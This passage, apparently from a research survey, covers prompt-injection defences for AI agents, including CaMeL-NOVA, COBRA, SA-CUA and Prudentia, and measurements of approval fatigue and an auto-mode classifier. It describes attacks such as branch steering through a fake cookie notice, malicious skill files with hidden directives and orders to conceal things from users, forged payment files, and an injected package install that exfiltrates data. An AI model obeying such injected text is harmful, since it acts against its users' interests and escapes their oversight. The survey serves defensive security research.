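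The model could still pick the wrong vendor. No trusted record contains the amount, so the policy caps it at $5,000, but an inflated bill below that limit would pass. The accounts assistant could check the amount better because it can compare the invoice with a purchase order.

### Planning computer use in advance

False answers can cause trouble at more points when a plan has many branches. Agents that operate a computer through its screen need such plans if the planner isn't allowed to see the screen, because it has no information about whether a browser is open, where a button is, or whether a cookie notice covers the page. Most of these agents take a new screenshot before each step, which exposes the model that chooses actions to everything on the page.

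Foerster and colleagues therefore adapted CaMeL, which already plans in advance. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, repeats three steps:

1. Observe: a quarantined vision model describes the screen or returns the coordinates of a button.
2. Verify: a quarantined model compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a browser is open", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act: the interpreter follows the branch for that answer and clicks or types.

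The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, and reported that it improved a small open model's performance by up to 19%. This figure compares three attempts with the design to one attempt without it. Of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, the model UI-TARS completed 60 on its own in a single attempt. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three, although a more capable model wrote the plans.

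The paper also reports that larger models kept up to 57% of their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without the defence, and with CaMeL-NOVA it completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five. The benchmark showed which attempts had succeeded, but a real user would need some other way to pick the successful one.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. With each of three vision models, CaMeL-NOVA completed between 39 and 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. In a smaller test of nine planners on 17 tasks, the best completed 12 and the worst 4.

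### Branch steering

An attacker cannot add an action to a plan written in advance, but false information on the screen can determine which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, many plans include a step that accepts a cookie notice. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the vision model may return the advertisement's coordinates, and the agent, still following its plan exactly, clicks there and opens the advertiser's site.

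The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. One false answer can send the agent to another website or make its task fail. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer, and at least two false answers that fit together. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something out.

The researchers tested two defences that check for inconsistencies. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. The other makes the same comparison and also has a second vision model check the screenshot.

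| Check | Attacks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and second vision model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The rows do not show which check is better, because each was tested on a different version of the fake cookie notice. The estimates are also rough, with only ten attacks per check. For a result of 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88%. Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices. In a separate test, an image optimised to mislead the vision model got past both checks. The full set of checks used about 3.5 times as many tokens as CaMeL-NOVA alone.

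### Limits for each branch

COBRA, the system described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), restricts what a branch can do instead of trying to recognise false observations. Before COBRA looks at any page, a model writes the plan and sets limits on the websites, operations and argument values allowed in each branch. Ordinary code then checks every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits.

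The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks for this kind of attack. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, which runs without CaMeL's policies. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on harmless tasks. The researchers designed each group of attacks to test a particular part of COBRA, which makes the perfect score less surprising. When they switched off the relevant part, 174 of the 199 attacks succeeded.

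The protection works only if the limits are right. In a check of 30 cases, the model wrote suitable limits for 28. Of the other two, one blocked a legitimate operation and one allowed an unauthorised one. COBRA also needs a description of each website's operations to distinguish, say, posting a comment from adding an access key. In a test on existing attacks, 14 of 19 succeeded when COBRA could restrict only which websites the agent contacted, and none succeeded when it had descriptions of the sites.

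If a request leaves out an important value, COBRA is supposed to ask the user for it. It did so in 20 of 22 such cases. In a follow-up test, a simulated user supplied the missing value, and COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks. When the user instead told it to use the value on file, it stopped safely every time but completed none of the tasks.

Models still complete fewer tasks when they plan without seeing the screen. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, the rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%.

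Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish whether a branch condition is true. If a user asks an agent to order from the cheaper of two approved shops, the plan must allow an order from either. A false price on one shop's page can then determine which shop gets the order. The order request may contain only a product number, so COBRA has no price to check.

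## Tasks in which untrusted text must decide what happens

In the shopping example that COBRA cannot fully protect, a seller's page influences which of two approved orders the agent places. Other tasks leave far more to strangers' text. A user may ask an agent to carry out the steps in a document, or to fix whatever a bug report describes. Such tasks are the basis of an argument against any design that keeps untrusted text away from decisions:

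1. Some useful tasks depend on instructions that the user did not write and the harness cannot trust.
2. An agent can do such a task only if that text influences which actions it takes.
3. A typed interface lets untrusted text pick from a short list that the designer wrote in advance, and nothing else.
4. The designer must therefore give up the task or make an exception.

Let a(d) be the actions the user wants when the untrusted document is d. If a(d₁) ≠ a(d₂) for some pair of documents, an agent that takes the wanted actions in both cases lets untrusted input change what it does, which violates noninterference. Tracking untrusted data more accurately would not resolve this conflict, because the user asked for the document to influence the agent's actions.

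A typed interface does let untrusted text have some influence, but only over which of its possible answers the quarantined model returns. The argument therefore applies in full only when documents can call for more courses of action than there are possible answers. Foerster and colleagues describe tasks whose action sequence comes from untrusted data as a fundamental limitation of dual-LLM designs.

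### How much the text has to decide

"Do what this document says" is the extreme case, because nobody can list the possible actions beforehand. CaMeL's planner once responded to such a request with a branch for nearly every tool, which kept the plan fixed but let the document control which branches ran. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) sends these tasks back to the user. Before the agent starts, a classifier checks whether the request describes the needed values precisely enough for the agent to verify them. "Follow the instructions on screen" fails this check, while "Install the package that prints colored output to the terminal" passes even though it does not name the package.

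Untrusted text controls less when an agent learns an unfamiliar programming interface from its manual. The user has already set the goal, and the manual supplies the operations' names and arguments. A planner cannot list operations it has never seen, but the harness can fix which server the agent may contact and which access key it may use. A forged manual could then make the agent delete a record instead of archiving it, but could not make it send the key to another server.

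A bug report differs from the earlier examples because much of the information it contributes fits into typed fields. Jacob and colleagues' agent, when given such fields instead of the report, still made about two thirds as many repairs as the undefended agent. The second premise is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer can measure how much of a task an agent can still do without the free text.

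### Skills as programs

A user who installs a skill chooses to accept a stranger's instructions. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) explains that these instructions are prose in a file called SKILL.md, sometimes accompanied by scripts. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million skills, and they warn against thinking of a skill as a fixed workflow. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

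Operating systems and browsers routinely run downloaded code, but they track where it came from and confine it. A website's owner can list the permitted sources of scripts and put embedded content in a frame with fewer rights. A phone app has to declare its permissions. These limits hold whatever the code contains, because the code can reach files and networks only through interfaces that the system controls.

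A harness can confine a skill's scripts in the same way, but not its prose, which enters the agent's context instead of running in a separate process. From there, the prose can influence every later call that the agent makes with the user's authority. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each skill its own permissions, so that a weather skill could not read private email. To enforce them, the harness would have to identify which skill prompted each call, which it cannot do when several skills share a context.

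Attackers already exploit the prose instructions in skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) analyses 157 confirmed malicious skills and finds that 532 of their 632 vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md. The files contained false urgency, hidden directives and orders to keep things from the user. A scanner that checks only code would miss most of these vulnerabilities.

The estimated share of malicious skills depends on which registries a study covers. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or 0.16%. It also cites a report that attackers had planted more than 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, about a fifth of the total there.

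### No-execute memory

Processors once had a similar problem because ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and can make the processor run the attacker's bytes as instructions. Operating systems now use a hardware feature to make each page (a fixed-size block) of memory writable or executable, but never both. The attacker can still write bytes into a data page, but the processor will not run them.

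This rule, known as W⊕X, does not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attackers can instead chain together pieces of code already in executable pages. Branch steering is similar, because the attacker adds no action to the agent's plan and only influences which of the existing actions run.

The processor can enforce W⊕X because fetching an instruction and reading data are separate operations, and it checks the page's flag for each. A language model uses the same operation, computing the next token from the whole context, whether a passage serves as an order, a fact or an example. The harness can mark a passage as data, but there is no later execution step at which it could block that passage.

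Whether text should be marked as data or as an instruction also depends on the task. The sentence "Call `close_ticket` with the ticket's number" in a manual is data if the user wants the manual translated, and an instruction if the user wants the ticket closed.

The dual-LLM pattern gets its protection from a stricter rule than the one for no-execute memory. A program may read data from a no-execute page, but the privileged model may not read untrusted text at all, which explains much of the lost utility.

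Some legitimate programs have to create code and then run it. A browser, for example, translates a website's scripts into machine instructions. Under W⊕X, it writes those instructions to a memory page and then asks the kernel to make that page executable and no longer writable, which the kernel can refuse to do. Information flow control has a comparable step called endorsement.

### Who may make an exception

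Endorsement marks selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification marks selected secret data as fit for release. Both change only the data's label, so their safety depends on who may grant them and what evidence is required.

A fixed rule can grant endorsements in place of a person. Seip and colleagues built such a rule into SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen and hides untrusted regions of that screen from its privileged model. For example, a user might want the package that prints coloured text, and a forum post might recommend `termcolor`.

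1. A component that has not seen the post works out the expected answer from trusted sources, such as the user's request or what the model knew before the task began. The expectation may be one value, a short list or a pattern.
2. The quarantined model extracts the package name from the post.
3. Ordinary code compares the name with the expectation. If they match, the privileged model may read the name and use it.

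An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot make it accept a name of their choosing. The method also works for shell commands. Code splits a command into its parts, checks that the program suits the purpose the privileged model requested, and verifies each argument separately. It rejects anything it cannot analyse, such as a loop.

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 65 tasks in which the injected text presents a harmful step as necessary for the user's goal, and on 36 ordinary desktop tasks. The table gives the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

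| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| Foerster and colleagues' CaMeL-based agent | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |

On the attacked tasks, endorsement recovered most of the performance lost by planning without seeing the screen, but it recovered much less on the ordinary tasks. Several ordinary tasks require the agent to act on information it cannot check elsewhere. For example, if the user wants to buy a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence that it does. The rules also need a trusted source to compare against. Seip and colleagues used the code-hosting site GitHub as one, although anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

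*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify making an exception and applying a less restrictive label. This would suit the manual for an unfamiliar interface. But a signature shows only where the text came from, and the author of a malicious skill can sign it too. The paper therefore requires a policy to authorise each exception and the harness to keep checking the calls that follow.

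The user can grant an exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES into an agent called Prudentia, which can ask the user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If an email lists ten jobs and the user endorses it, the agent does all ten without further approval. Without endorsement, the email would make the context untrusted, and the user would have to approve ten separate calls. But if the user endorses the email and overlooks an instruction hidden in it, the integrity check will not stop the calls that instruction causes.

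Kolluri and colleagues left out a matching option for declassification. Whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, and they think a request to approve one particular call captures the situation better. Their policy does include a narrow automatic release, which lets the agent send data to someone outside the data's list of readers if the agent decided to do so in a trusted context. A user can therefore have the agent forward a private file to a new contact, but an untrusted email cannot cause the same release.

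A second model could evaluate each value, but Seip and colleagues advise against showing it the value that needs endorsement, because text in the value could influence the decision. For example, a package name could contain a phrase such as "this is the right package".

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many approval requests stop paying attention to them. They can avoid the requests by using a sandbox, which needs new settings for each new capability, or by turning the checks off.

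Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone shows little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

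The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. But Anthropic found that 62% of real users had also at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

People do consider some requests for approval. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This might be a reason to ask users to endorse one document rather than approve ten tool calls. However, users may reject plans only because the plans are poor, and nobody has tested whether people notice an injection in a text they are asked to endorse.

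### Fewer and better requests

Kolluri and colleagues measured how much an agent can do before it needs a person's approval. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed without any approval.

| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
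| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia has access to the policies and the label of its own context, so it can plan to avoid calls that would need approval. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2%, compared with 75.7%). The difference in approvals was much smaller with o3-mini, at about 17 for Prudentia and 18.8 for FIDES.

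These counts assume that the user approves every legitimate call and stops every malicious one. Asking the user less often should help, but Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

A request for approval can also show the user what a command would actually do. In an example from *Flowsh*, a user wants to compare a confidential project with published research, and a downloaded paper contains instructions for the agent to install a package that secretly sends the project's design to an attacker. A person who sees only the installation command has little reason to refuse. *Flowsh* runs each command in a sandbox, records which files it reads, and holds its file changes in a separate layer until the command ends. If the policy forbids a change, the user sees that the command would alter protected files and decides whether to allow it. Network requests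 can't be undone, so *Flowsh* blocks any that the policy forbids and lets the agent ask for approval to try again.

On 17 office-style tasks, *Flowsh* needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that requests approval for anything it cannot prove safe. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it needed 22.5 times fewer. Its task completion rate was lower by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively.

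*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes reusing one approval for all the calls that carry out the same decision, but treats the right limits on this reuse as an open problem. For example, approval to pay 4,200 euros to account 1180 might reasonably cover looking up the account and filing the receipt, but not making a second payment.

### A model as the approver

Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used a classifier instead of a person to review each tool call on most individual and team plans. The classifier blocks calls that look destructive or outside the user's intent. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed 6 that a tester had refused.

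Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time without it. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model.

Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. In a separate test, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

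### The AgentDojo cases that several systems fail

An approver who understands the task may still be unable to tell a forged request from a genuine one. CaMeL and Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, both failed on one AgentDojo task. The user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The forged request has the same source, type and label that a genuine request would have.

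To stop the attack, the agent would have to find the text suspicious because of its meaning, or the harness would have to forbid all payments based on untrusted files. When Garby and colleagues removed Randori's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that require the agent to act on a file.

They observe that the same few failures remain in four independent systems: Randori, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT, which controls agents through the type system of the programming language Scala. They read these cases as "the semantic limit of information-flow defences", not as a weakness of any one design.

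The agreement between the papers is weaker than it sounds, because it combines two different cases. Only Randori and CaMeL include the payment case. CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT all include the case of the hotel review quoted word for word, but that result mostly reflects how AgentDojo scores answers.

The payment case supports their conclusion on its own. Labels record where data came from, so they cannot distinguish the right instructions from the wrong ones when both are in the same file. A second source, such as the supplier register in the invoice example, would show which are right, but the user named only the file.

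### Redesign, refuse or rely on the model

Designers can often rewrite a task so that free text never selects an action. For example, an email may identify which approved supplier sent an invoice, while the account comes from the supplier register. The best evidence for this approach comes from tasks with a natural list of choices. Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, for instance, lost no utility when it received only time slots. The approach is more limited in bug repair and desktop work, where the typed or verified values left out information that the agent needed.

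Others accept the loss in return for a guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates this loss, because it allows the defended agent no human approvals but in effect gives the undefended agent unlimited ones. When neither agent can rely on a person, the defended agent, Prudentia, completes more than twice as many tasks as the undefended one.

Better models may also make up for some of the loss. Jacob and colleagues note that their defended agent scored 45.0% on bug repair, close to the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, achieved without a defence, though on a larger set of bugs. Accepting fewer completed tasks in return for security makes most sense for payments and private records, where one mistake can do more harm than many unfinished tasks.

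Applying either approach to prose skills and open-ended documents would remove most of the task, so a person or model has to judge what the text means. Recent models do this better than earlier ones. Seip and colleagues gave ten difficult injections to two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, each time sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Nobody adapted these attacks to Opus 5, and adaptive attackers have broken other trained defences that looked nearly perfect on fixed tests.

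Limits outside the model determine how much harm a wrong judgement can cause. A skill that runs in an agent without a mail account can produce a bad answer but cannot email anyone. The strongest evidence for such limits comes from a version of the *Flowsh* test in which nobody was available to approve anything. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the injection.
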